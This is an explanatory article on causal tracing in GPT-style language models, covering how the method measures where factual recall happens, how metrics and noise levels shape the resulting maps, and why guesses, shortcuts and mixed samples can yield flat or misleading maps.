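# When causal tracing finds no recall site: weak prompts, ambiguous prompts and facts the model does not know

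## What does causal tracing measure, and what is an absent recall signal?

Causal tracing finds which internal states of a language model carry the information behind a factual answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method under that name, building on an older statistical technique called causal mediation analysis. The experimenter damages the part of a sentence that names its subject, then repairs the model's internal states one at a time and checks whether the answer comes back. The results are plotted as a map of the model, with bright cells where a repair helped. For many facts, the map has a bright patch in a characteristic place, which Meng and colleagues took to be where the model recalls the fact. For other facts the patch is missing, which can have several causes.

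### Tokens, layers and the fact triple

A GPT-style model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model that has learned this fact should give "Seattle" much of the probability. Researchers write the fact as a fact triple of subject, relation and object: (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The prompt states the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object.

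Between the text and the prediction lies a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model at the centre of the 2022 work, has 48 of them. At every layer each token position has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, and the layer updates that state by adding two contributions:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *i* is the token position and *l* is the layer. The term *a* comes from the attention sublayer, which brings in information from the same position and earlier ones. The term *m* comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The model computes its prediction from the hidden state of the last token in the last layer. Only attention can move information between positions, so it must carry whatever the model has stored about the Space Needle from the position of "Needle" to the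 position of "downtown" before that information can affect the answer.

### The three runs

In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt while the experimenter saves every hidden state. The experimenter also records the probability of one answer token, which is the clean probability, and tracks the same token throughout the procedure. This traced token is usually the correct answer, but some traces use the model's top prediction, whether or not it is correct.

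In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that enter the first layer, and leaves the words "is in downtown" unchanged. Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings and repeated each trace with ten different draws. Because the noise obscures the subject's name, the model will probably answer something other than "Seattle".

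The restored run starts with the same noise, but the experimenter replaces the damaged hidden state at one position and layer with the clean copy saved earlier, then lets the later computation proceed from there. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that state carried information needed for the answer. Repeating this for every position and layer completes the map.

Two subtractions give the numbers. With *o* for the traced token,

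$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect of } h_i^{(l)} = P_{\text{restored at } i,l}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Averaging the total effect and the indirect effect over many prompts gives the average total effect and the average indirect effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 40% after one state is restored. The total effect is 55 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that state is 35. Some later studies divide the indirect effect by the total effect to get a normalised indirect effect. Here it is 64%, meaning that restoring the state recovered 64% of the lost probability.

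*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes causal tracing as an estimate of how much information about the true answer a hidden state contains. This description is useful if one remembers that a hidden state exists only while the model processes a particular sentence, whereas stored facts are in the weights. To argue from hidden states to stored facts, Meng and colleagues needed a separate experiment, in which they rewrote the weights of a single MLP layer. An absent recall signal is likewise primarily an observation about how the model processes one sentence.

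Some cells also show an effect for reasons that have little to do with recall. Restoring the last token's state in the last layer always brings back the full clean probability, because the model reads its answer from that state. If the subject is a single token, restoring its embedding undoes the damage. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which studies the wider family of methods that includes causal tracing, discounts the large MLP effects in GPT-2's first three layers because the first MLP strongly influences the model's output on any task. A map whose total effect is above zero will therefore always show an effect somewhere, so the test for recall is whether any cells between these early and final states also show one.

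### The 2022 result in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly under their selection rule. Adding noise to the subject cut the correct token's mean probability from 27.0% to 8.47%, an average total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring just one of the hundreds of hidden states in the grid, at the subject's last token, recovered up to 8.7 points on average, a little under half of what the noise had removed. The peak was at layer 15, counting from zero.

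This peak in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, is the early site. A late site appears in the last layers, at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues called the late site unsurprising because it lies immediately before the prediction. The early site was the new finding. When GPT-2 XL reaches "Needle", it has not yet processed the words that show the answer should be a location, but its state already contains much of the information needed for the answer.

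Restoring the two sublayers separately gave a peak average indirect effect at the early site of 6.6 points for the MLP and 1.6 for attention at the same token. Attention mattered more at the late site. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring single sublayers had almost no effect, so they are not quite comparable with the 8.7 points from restoring one hidden state. A hidden state is the running total of everything earlier layers have added at that position, so restoring it restores all of those contributions together.

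To test the role of the MLPs more directly, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at the subject while keeping the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restorations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs receive a representation of the subject and output stored properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

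The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about the layer-15 peak. The main text reports a gain of 8.7 percentage points over the corrupted probability of 8.47%, which would put the average probability after restoration at about 17.2%. The appendix gives 15.0%, a gain of only 6.5 points. It gives the same 15.0% for MLP windows centred on layer 17, which fits the main text's gain of 6.6 points there. The appendix's layer-15 figure seems likely to be a copying error, so the main text's 8.7 is probably safer to use.

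The averages also hide variation between prompts. When Meng and colleagues chose the best MLP window for each prompt separately, the restored probability averaged 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%. At the best fixed location it averaged 15.0%. Taking the maximum of many noisy cells inflates the 23.6% figure, but much of the gap probably reflects prompts that peak in different places. The clean probabilities were also not especially high for facts the model supposedly "knew". Because their mean was 27.0%, at most 54% of the prompts can have had a clean probability of one half or more.

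The early site has held up well in averaged results across models, so its absence calls for some explanation. Meng and colleagues also found it in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports it in two multilingual models, EuroLLM and mT5. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found both sites in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in two models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. For knowledge of rules, as opposed to facts about named things, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the strongest effects at the subject's last token, although the effects for formulas peak in much earlier layers than those for worked instances.

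### A trace without a decisive state

The paper that introduced causal tracing includes an example map of such a case, which Meng and colleagues caption "a typical low-confidence trace". The model predicts that the subject plays the piano, but no window of MLP layers within the subject's name appears decisive. The prediction seems to be a guess based on the word "performing" in the prompt.

Someone who is performing may well be playing an instrument, and the piano is a reasonable guess for a person you know nothing about. If the answer came only from that association, the model retrieved nothing about the person, so there was no lookup for the map to show. The noise was added to the name and not directly to "performing", so restoring the state at that word can help only to the extent that noise from the name had reached it through attention. A bright cell there would mean that the model was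 combining the word with something about the name, perhaps only that it looked like a musician's.

An independent rerun of the method, mostly on GPT-2, led to the same general remark that traces are less decisive when the model is unsure of the next token or when that token does not state a fact. These observations are not measurements, but they raise the possibility that some maps lack a recall site because the sentence contained nothing definite for the model to recall.

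### Three kinds of flat map

Here, a flat map is a causal-tracing map with no clear peak at the early site. A map with no peak at the subject's last token may still have one earlier in the subject. Meng and colleagues found the decisive state at "Windows" in a sentence about the maker of Windows Media Player, and at "Mitsubishi" in one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. Anyone who checked only the last token would wrongly count these maps as flat. Flat maps come in three kinds, which differ in their total effect and in where restoration helped.

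In a **no-effect map**, the total effect is close to zero. The noise barely lowered the traced token's probability, so no restoration could raise it by much, and there is no effect to localise. Weak noise can cause this. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise to one standard deviation, average total effects became very small and the contributions of individual states were hard to make out. A low clean probability can also cause it. If the clean probability is 2%, noise can remove at most two percentage points. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by tracing only facts with a sufficient gap between the clean and noised runs.

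The total effect can also be small because the answer does not depend on the name, and the standard example, "The Space Needle is located in downtown", may be such a case. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) decoded GPT-2 XL's intermediate states into words for this prompt. "Seattle" was among the ten likeliest candidates by layer 3, well before layer 18, where causal tracing placed the fact. In a rewording that also ended in "downtown", "Seattle" appeared at layer 2, and causal tracing placed the fact at layer 14. When they moved "downtown" to the front of the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared early, and they suspect a direct association between the two words. This evidence comes from a few sentences in one model, but noise on "Space Needle" does leave "downtown" intact, so any probability that "Seattle" owes to "downtown" alone will remain in the corrupted run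 and be subtracted out of the total effect.

In a **late-only map**, the noise makes the answer much less probable, and only restoring late-layer states near the end of the prompt recovers it. This means the subject's name affected the answer and its influence reached the last token, but no single state at the subject carried enough of that influence to restore the answer.

A **scattered map** also has a real total effect, but no single site, early or late, accounts for it. Meng and colleagues show one prompt that may be an example, in which the subject's last token had only a weak effect and no other token in the name was dominant. Restoring the final hidden state always recovers the whole effect, so a map of hidden states always has a strong site in its top corner, even if the rest is scattered. Separate maps for MLP and attention windows are better for telling a scattered map from a late-only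 one, because no window in them is guaranteed to recover the effect.

The piano trace has no decisive MLP window, so it could be a no-effect map or a late-only one. Which it is depends on how far the noise lowered the probability of "piano".

### Poor test, missing knowledge or diffuse storage

The flat maps have three possible explanations. The prompt or the procedure may have been a poor test of a fact that the model does store in one place. The model may lack the fact and have answered from a cue or by guessing. Or the model may store the fact across many components, none of which can restore the answer alone. We would learn something new about how models store facts only if this last explanation, the diffuse storage hypothesis, were correct.

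There is some evidence that a recall signal can be absent because the test is poor. Zhang and Nanda traced 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, replacing causal tracing's noise with a swap of names, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The clear MLP peak that noise had produced around layer 16 no longer stood out. Across window sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with swapping. The model and prompts were the same, so the difference has to come from the procedure. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in normal use, but they don't go so far as to call the noise results illusory.

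*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) covers missing knowledge. It first sorted completions by how the model had probably arrived at them, then applied causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL, only the facts the model had probably memorised gave a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token, while guesses depended on late layers at the prompt's last token.

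Park and Jo argue for diffuse storage, concluding that their two masked-diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions than comparable left-to-right models. The early site was in the usual place but much fainter, and the difference persisted when they compared facts with similar clean probabilities. Matching on clean probability removes one obvious alternative explanation, but it doesn't show that the same noise disrupts both kinds of model in the same way, so their conclusion is plausible but not proven.

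The total effect helps a little in narrowing down why a recall signal is absent. If a model uses the subject's name to retrieve a fact, corrupting the name should lower the answer's probability, no matter how many components store the fact. Diffuse storage therefore predicts a real total effect with no dominant site, so a no-effect map is not evidence for it. Late-only and scattered maps are harder to interpret, because either a fact stored across many components or a guess that depends weakly on how the name sounds could produce them.

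## Why does a low probability for the right answer shrink the measured effects?

Suppose a model recalls two facts in the same way and at the same site, but gives one answer a probability of 60% and the other 2%. Causal tracing will produce a much fainter map for the second fact, because it measures effects as changes in the answer's probability and a 2% answer has little probability to lose or regain. Some of the missing signal on weak prompts therefore comes from how the effect is calculated, and anyone reading a flat map has to allow for this before asking whether the model lacks the fact or stores it diffusely.

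### The ceiling and the slope

The total effect cannot exceed the clean probability, which differs between models as well as between prompts. The clean probability averaged 27% in the 2022 traces of GPT-2 XL. Park and Jo took their facts from the same collection, kept those that each model answered correctly, and found a mean of 71% for LLaMA-3-8B and 49% for Qwen2.5-7B. The peak indirect effect in GPT-2 XL was 8.7 percentage points, about a third of that model's mean clean probability. The same 8.7 points would be about an eighth of the mean for LLaMA-3-8B.

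The second cause lies in how a model turns its raw scores into probabilities. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, exponentiates all the logits and divides each result by their sum. If a component raises the answer's logit by some amount and leaves the others alone, the answer's log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), rise by exactly that amount. How far the probability moves depends on where it started. With *L* for the log-odds,

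$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dL} = p(1-p)$$

The slope is 0.24 at a probability of 60% and just under 0.02 at 2%.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that logits are the more natural unit for this kind of model because the layers' contributions add up. A component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit but cannot easily add a fixed number of percentage points to a probability. They note that raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. By the formula above, the same gain takes an answer from 0.16% to about 1.2%, or from 14% to about 55%.

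Suppose the noise lowers the answer's log-odds by 3 and restoring one state recovers half of that. The internal change is the same for both facts.

| | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probability | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Corrupted probability | 0.069 | 0.0010 |
| Restored probability | 0.251 | 0.0045 |
| Total effect | 0.531 | 0.0190 |
| Indirect effect | 0.181 | 0.0035 |
| Normalised indirect effect | 0.34 | 0.19 |
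| Gain in log-probability | 1.28 | 1.50 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The indirect effect is about fifty times smaller for the unlikely answer. The restored run starts from the corrupted probability, where the slopes for the two facts are about 0.065 and 0.001, a much larger gap than the twelvefold difference at the clean probabilities. On a colour scale that suits the first fact, the map of the second would look blank.

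The curve flattens again near certainty. The same noise lowers a clean probability of 99% to 83%, and the same restoration raises it to 96%, so the indirect effect is under 13 points. A fact the model knows extremely well can therefore give a weaker map than one it knows moderately well, although the loss is much smaller than at low probabilities.

### Dividing by the total effect

The obvious remedy is the normalised indirect effect. Saynova and colleagues used it because they suspected that a few confident prompts were driving the raw averages, which in their mixed samples turned out to be the case. Their version takes the absolute value of the total effect:

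$$\text{NIE} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)}{\left|P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)\right|}$$

In the worked example, normalising shrinks a fiftyfold gap to less than a twofold one, 0.34 against 0.19. A gap remains because the ratio still uses probabilities. An unlikely answer stays on the part of the curve where probability rises faster as log-odds increase, so restoring the first half of the lost log-odds restores much less than half of the lost probability. With the same noise and the same half-restoration, the normalised effect approaches 0.18 as the clean probability approaches zero, and 0.82 as it approaches one. The difference between "recovered 18%" and "recovered 82%" could therefore come entirely from the shape of the curve rather than from how the model stores the two facts. The same bias probably contributes to Park and Jo's finding that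 the normalised peak was higher for the most confident third of facts than for the least confident third in all four of their models.

The denominator is an absolute value because noise sometimes makes the traced token more likely, which makes the total effect negative. Saynova and colleagues found 22 such prompts among 1,209 that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, most of them with wording that may give the answer away. One pattern ends in "is affiliated with the religion of", and the stored prediction is always "Islam". If noise raises a probability by 10 points and a restoration then lowers it by 5, the plain ratio is +0.5, which looks like a half-successful recovery. With the absolute value it is −0.5, so the sign at least shows that the restoration lowered the probability.

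A total effect near zero causes a worse problem, because dividing by it inflates small changes. Suppose the clean probability is 0.0020 and the corrupted one is 0.0015. If restoring a state raises the answer's probability to 0.0035, a change of 0.2 percentage points, the normalised effect is 4, or 400%. Saynova and colleagues found values above 1 or below −1 mainly for low-probability predictions. They capped the effect at those limits, reasoning that restoring a state should not bring back more than the clean run had.

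The reason for the cap is sensible but not strictly true. Some components work against the right answer, and a run in which noise still disables them can give that answer a higher probability than the clean run does. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem in circuit analysis, where an incomplete set of components can appear to recover more than the full performance. The cap also leaves the unstable prompt in the average. The fact in the last paragraph counts as 1.0, three times the value of the likely fact in the table, although its effect may be due to chance variation in the noise.

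Other ways of handling small denominators have their own drawbacks. Park and Jo dropped facts with a clean probability under 0.1 when they compared models at equal confidence. This seems to me the safest choice for comparing models, but it removes exactly the prompts where the model may not know the fact. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how models read values off bar charts, leaves its ratios uncapped and reports that no denominator fell below one millionth. That check rules out division by nearly zero, but a denominator of 0.01 would pass it and still multiply every random fluctuation by a hundred.

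One can also average the effects before dividing, which gave the figure of a little under half for GPT-2 XL. The result is stable, but it again depends mostly on the facts the model is confident about. For the two facts in the table, dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect gives 0.34, almost exactly the likely fact's own ratio, while averaging the two facts' ratios gives 0.26.

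Dividing the gain by the corrupted probability can reverse the bias. In the worked example, it gives 2.6 for the likely fact and 3.5 for the unlikely one. Zhang and Nanda tested a metric for arithmetic problems, devised by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, that includes this division. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping numbers, the metric produced an extremely sharp peak in GPT-J. They attributed the sharpness to the denominator, which is usually tiny after a swap and so magnifies the differences between layers.

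### Probability, log-probability and logit difference

Compression at the bottom of the probability scale has a second consequence, which affects well-known facts too. Large gains in log-odds raise the probability disproportionately more than small ones, so a peak looks sharper in probability than in logits. For the likely fact in the table, restoring a state that adds 0.5 to the log-odds raises the probability by 4 points, whereas restoring one that adds 1.5 raises it by 18.

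Zhang and Nanda compared probability and logit difference as metrics in GPT-2 XL. They restored windows of five MLP layers at every token of the prompt, added up the effects over all layers, and compared the sum at the subject's last token with the sum at the tokens in the middle of the subject. The facts were well known to the model, with a mean probability of 49% for the right answer on clean prompts. When they corrupted prompts by swapping names, the last token's sum was 4.33 times that of the middle tokens in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger sum when measured in logit difference. Some of the early site's prominence in published maps therefore comes from the choice of metric, and a map of the same model can look flatter in logits.

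A low probability also leaves little room to measure effects that reduce it further. Zhang and Nanda show this on a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, where the model reads that John and Mary went to the office and John gave a book to someone, and should answer "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads (subunits of the attention sublayer) that reduce the probability of the right name. After a swap of names, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no restoration could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was below their detection threshold. With a more thorough corruption that left the right name at 0.0005, probability revealed neither head, but logit difference still did. A fact that the model rates as unlikely has this problem even before corruption. At a corrupted probability of 0.0010, a component that strongly suppresses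 the answer can lower its probability by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

Log-probability avoids the compression for unlikely answers. Its slope against log-odds is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is small, so in the table the unlikely fact gains 1.50 and the likely one only 1.28. The scale flattens instead when the answer is already the most likely one. For weak prompts the bigger problem is that many things can raise a small probability. Suppose a restoration raises the probability of city names in general, and "Seattle" goes from 0.1% to 1%. The log-probability rises by 2.3, more than in the worked example, even though the model has retrieved nothing about the Space Needle except that it has a location. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a component can produce the same rise by suppressing competing answers, which may involve a different mechanism.

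Logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of a contrast answer, say "Milan". A general boost to cities then cancels out, which is a large part of why both Zhang and Nanda and Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it. But the difference can also rise because the contrast answer's logit falls. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is a particular danger when the corrupted run favours the contrast answer, as it will after a swap of names. Any restoration that merely damages the model will then lower the contrast answer's logit and look like a success. The remedy is to check the two logits separately. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* did so for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model whose MLP layers are divided into many small "experts", only a few of which process any given token. Restoring one expert's contribution at the end of the prompt raised the logit difference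 by 0.463 on average, of which 0.394 came from a rise in the true answer's logit.

A logit difference can also make an unlikely answer look well known. If "Seattle" has a probability of 2% and "Milan" 0.01%, their logits differ by 5.3. The facts in Zhang and Nanda's set had a mean clean probability of 49%, and their logit difference averaged 6.85 in GPT-2 XL. The two logit differences are not far apart, even though the model in the first case puts 98% of its probability on tokens other than "Seattle". Choosing a fair contrast is even harder when several answers are valid.

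Two studies from 2026 include safeguards against this. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a difference of probabilities alongside the logit difference for tasks where raw logits could mislead, for instance because neighbouring tokens take much of the probability. *Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, counts a changed answer only if the two candidate answers together have at least 30% of the probability. This threshold excludes restorations that wreck the output, but it would also exclude most traces of a fact with a clean probability of 2%.

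Papers from 2026 still use different metrics. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calls the normalised recovery of a logit difference standard, and *Test, then Route* uses it as its graded measure. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several metrics and chose an average logit difference, partly to avoid the "numerical compression" it had observed with probabilities. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* uses differences in log-probability summed over every token of an answer. This suits numbers that take several tokens to write, because multiplying the tokens' probabilities would make almost any long answer look unlikely. Studies of factual recall still commonly use probability. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) uses the plain difference in probability from 2022, and Park and Jo use the normalised difference. A faint map may mean less with the plain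 difference than with the normalised one, and neither kind of map can be compared directly with a map in logits.

### How much noise is enough

So far the noise has lowered the answer's log-odds by 3. If it lowers them by only 0.3, the likely fact drops from 60% to about 53%, a total effect of 7 points. Restoring half of the lost log-odds then recovers less than 4 points, about a fifth of the indirect effect in the table, even though the model knows the fact just as well as before. Meng and colleagues saw this when they reduced the noise to one standard deviation. The normalised effect is now 0.50 instead of 0.34, so normalising doesn't make traces with different noise strengths comparable either.

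Heimersheim and Nanda say that the method's success is highly sensitive to the noise level, and that noise only slightly weaker than the 2022 setting can leave the model able to complete the prompt correctly. They credit this observation to Zhang and Nanda, whose paper reports its noise experiments at the usual three standard deviations, so it is hard to say how small a reduction would have this effect. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* varied the noise while holding its chosen layer and expert fixed, and reports that the qualitative pattern survived. This is reassuring, but it covers only one site in one model, and the facts tested had already been selected because noise affected them.

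The size of three-standard-deviation noise also depends on how the standard deviation is estimated. Park and Jo estimate it from each model's subject-token embeddings, while *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* uses the whole embedding matrix. Even when the noise is set in the same way, two models may lose different amounts of log-odds. Saynova and colleagues average their total effects over ten noise draws, whereas *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* uses a single draw for each fact, so chance affects its result on any one prompt more.

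A simple check separates weak noise from a low ceiling, which is to divide the total effect by the clean probability:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)}{P_{\text{clean}}(o)}$$

For the two facts in the table this comes to 88% and 95%, so the noise removed most of the probability in both cases, even though one total effect is 53 points and the other 2. If the share is small, the noise may have been too weak, or the answer may not depend on the subject's name. Besides the 22 prompts with a negative total effect, Saynova and colleagues found 37 for which noise removed less than 40% of the probability. Some of these gave the answer away, such as a prompt about an athlete that ends in "the sport of ice". Across all 1,209 prompts, the share removed was lower where the wording alone suggested the answer (a rank correlation of −0.41). Stronger noise on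 the name would remove little more of the probability for such prompts, but it would remove more for a fact like (Space Needle, located in, Seattle) if the model could still make out the name through the original noise.

### What a different metric can recover

Measuring effects in log-odds or log-probability instead of probability can reveal a site whose effect was too small to see. If the unlikely fact in the table had a flat map in probability, a map in log-odds would show the same 1.5-unit peak as the likely fact. This is worth trying on any faint map before drawing conclusions from it, and it takes little extra work because it uses the same model runs.

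The change of scale has a limit that follows from the formula. For one prompt and one draw of noise, probability, log-probability and log-odds always rise and fall together. Converting between them can make a peak taller or flatter, but it cannot change which cell is the highest. If the late site beats the early site in probability, it beats it in log-odds too. (A logit difference can break this rule, because it depends on the contrast answer as well, and so can an average over many prompts.)

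There is also some evidence that unlikely answers differ from likely ones in more than the height of their peaks. Saynova and colleagues compared high-probability with low-probability predictions, using the same proportions of recalled facts, shortcuts and guesses in each set. The low-probability set showed larger effects at the last token. The slope of the curve can't explain this, because for any given share of log-odds restored, a lower clean probability makes the normalised effect smaller. Unstable ratios could have inflated some of the values, but the result suggests that the models do handle unlikely answers somewhat differently.

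The correct answer's logit can rise without the model going on to predict that answer. When *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* restored its expert in Qwen3, the correct answer became more probable in 67% of cases and moved up the ranking in 66%, but it never ranked first.

No metric can show where the gain comes from. Suppose a model has stored nothing about a particular person but associates the name with Italy, and so gives "Rome" a 2% probability as the birthplace. Adding noise to the name will lower the logit of "Rome", and restoring the name's last token may well raise it again, producing a clear peak in the logit difference between "Rome" and "Oslo". The peak would be a real effect of the name on the answer, but the answer would still be a guess based on the name's apparent origin.

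## What do the maps look like for guesses, shortcuts and recalled facts?

A guess of "Rome" for someone with an Italian-sounding name could produce a peak at the name's last token. Finding out whether guesses usually do this requires sorting a model's answers by how it probably reached them and tracing each group separately. Saynova and colleagues did this for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in work first released in 2024 and published after peer review in 2025. They start from the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model may answer "Sweden" because it has stored where Lindgren was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. Both routes give a correct answer, so the common rule of tracing only correct answers does not separate them.

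### Sorting the answers

Saynova and colleagues named their sorted collections PrISM, for "Precise Identification of Scenarios for Model behavior". Each collection is specific to one model, because one model may have memorised a fact that another has to guess. The researchers sort each model's answers by three criteria.

The answer must be of a valid type, such as a place name after "was born in", so words like "the" and "a" don't qualify. For comparison, the researchers collected 1,000 pieces of generic text, each the opening of a Wikipedia sentence that begins with the article's subject and doesn't continue with a name or a number.

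The next criterion is stability across rewordings. Saynova and colleagues put each subject into at least five paraphrases of the same relation and recorded the model's top three predictions for each. They classed an answer as confident if it appeared in the top three for at least five paraphrases and as a guess if it appeared for only one, and they left out anything in between.

For the last criterion, they looked for surface cues that could have produced the answer, using three filters:

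- The overlap filter flags an answer that repeats part of the name, as when a model completes "San Salcos, the capital of" with "Sal".
- The name filter puts the subject into "[X] is a common name in the following country:", or the same sentence with "city", and flags the answer if it is among the ten likeliest tokens.
- The prompt filter replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and flags the answer if it is still among the ten likeliest.

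A cue can be present without the model relying on it, so they also used Wikipedia page views in 2019 as a rough sign of whether the model had memorised the fact. They treated a fact as likely to be memorised if its subject averaged more than 1,000 views.

An answer counts as exact recall if it is stable and correct, its subject is above the page-view threshold, and no filter flagged it. A guess is an answer, right or wrong, that appears for only one paraphrase and concerns a subject below the threshold. For shortcuts, Saynova and colleagues invented subjects with an online name generator and checked that none matched an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A model can't have memorised the citizenship of someone who doesn't exist, so a stable answer must come from something other than recall. They kept the stable answers for which they found exactly one type of cue.

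| | Guess | Shortcut | Exact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example prompt (GPT-2 XL) | Sonar Kollektiv originated in | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of | Thomas Ong is a citizen of |
| Traced answer | Russia (correct: Berlin) | Ukraine | Singapore (correct) |
| Paraphrases with that answer | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Page views | 215 | 0 (invented) | 1,418 |
| Prompts (distinct facts), GPT-2 XL | 3,282 (3,181) | 8,352 (1,868) | 1,322 (191) |
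| Prompts (distinct facts), Llama 2 7B | 2,917 (2,846) | 8,414 (1,960) | 5,481 (580) |
| Prompts (distinct facts), Llama 2 13B | 2,822 (2,220) | 9,224 (2,062) | 5,995 (601) |

The stability criterion is stricter for some relations than for others. Birthplace has five paraphrases, and a confident answer must appear for all of them, whereas country of origin has sixteen, so an answer can be missing from eleven and still count as confident. The paraphrases also differ slightly in meaning, since "is originally from" is more likely to be completed with a country than "was born in" is. The guess collection includes GPT-2 XL's answer "England" for "Haydn Bendall is originally from", where the reference answer is "Essex", which is in England. Some of the guesses are therefore true but less specific than the reference answer.

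GPT-2 XL's 1,322 exact-recall prompts cover only 191 distinct facts, with about seven wordings each, whereas nearly every guess concerns a different fact. A thousand traced recall prompts from GPT-2 XL therefore contain far fewer than a thousand independent observations, and error bands calculated as if the prompts were independent will be too narrow. The two Llama collections suffer less from this problem because they have around 600 facts each.

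### The maps for each kind of answer

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts of each kind using the settings of the 2022 work and averaged the normalised indirect effects of the MLP layers. They grouped the token positions so that prompts of different lengths could be averaged together.

Only exact recall produced the classic map, with a clear peak at the early site. For guesses, the decisive states were at the late site. Generic text had a similar late peak and showed no important state at the subject. The late peak was much smaller for exact recall than for guesses or generic text, and Saynova and colleagues suggest that a large late peak may indicate that the model is not recalling a fact. Shortcuts had no decisive site, although the subject's last token mattered more for them than for generic text. The maps for the two Llama models supported the same conclusions.

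These are averages, and individual prompts vary. A small classifier that the same researchers trained on the maps identified the kind of answer correctly only about three-quarters of the time.

The flat average for shortcuts combines at least two processes. GPT-2 XL completes "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" with "Canada", and the prompt filter indicates that it would also rank "Canada" highly after "She has a citizenship of". Noise on "Balo Windhair" leaves the wording that cues this answer intact, so restoring activations can recover little. The answer "Ukraine" for Serok Nuvrome depends on how the name looks, so noise on the name destroys the cue. Saynova and colleagues traced the two types separately and found that the prompt's last token mattered more, relative to the subject's last token, for answers based on the wording than for answers based on the name. An average over both types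 therefore understates how much the name matters for name-based answers and overstates it for wording-based ones.

### A classic peak from a mixed sample

Saynova and colleagues also traced a mixed sample of 330 recalled facts, 340 shortcuts and 330 guesses. The averaged map peaked at the early site, much like the published maps from 2022, although 67% of the prompts were not exact recall. Someone who saw only this map could reasonably conclude that the model looks up facts at the early site, but that conclusion would be unsupported for two thirds of the sample.

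The result is less surprising than it may sound, because the average of a mixture is just the weighted average of its parts. If one part has a strong peak and the others are roughly flat at the same place, the mixture will have a weaker peak there. Raw indirect effects make the imbalance worse, because prompts with a large total effect weigh more. Suppose, with invented figures, that the three kinds of answer behave as follows:

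| | Number of prompts | Total effect | Normalised effect at the early site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 330 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shortcut | 340 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Guess | 330 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The raw indirect effect at the early site would average 0.056, about 31% of the average total effect. Recalled facts would account for 94% of that peak, though they make up a third of the sample. If each prompt's effect were normalised before averaging, the early-site average would be only 0.18, and recalled facts would account for 75% of it.

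Saynova and colleagues found a change in the same direction in real data. Exact recall dominated the raw map of the mixture, and normalising gave a weaker peak at the subject's last token. They suggest comparing the raw and normalised maps of a new dataset, because a large difference may mean that the dataset mixes different kinds of prompt. The comparison can't identify those kinds. The two maps could also differ for a dataset of only recalled facts if their clean probabilities were very different, because the normalised effect itself varies with probability.

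The mixture shows that a classic peak doesn't require a sample made up of recalled facts, but it doesn't show that earlier studies used such a mixture. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge this, although their audit of the facts used with GPT-2 XL found hundreds of possible shortcuts. A strong peak in the average is therefore little evidence of how many individual prompts have one. A flat map for one prompt in a sample like this may need no special explanation, because the prompt may be among the two thirds that never had an early site.

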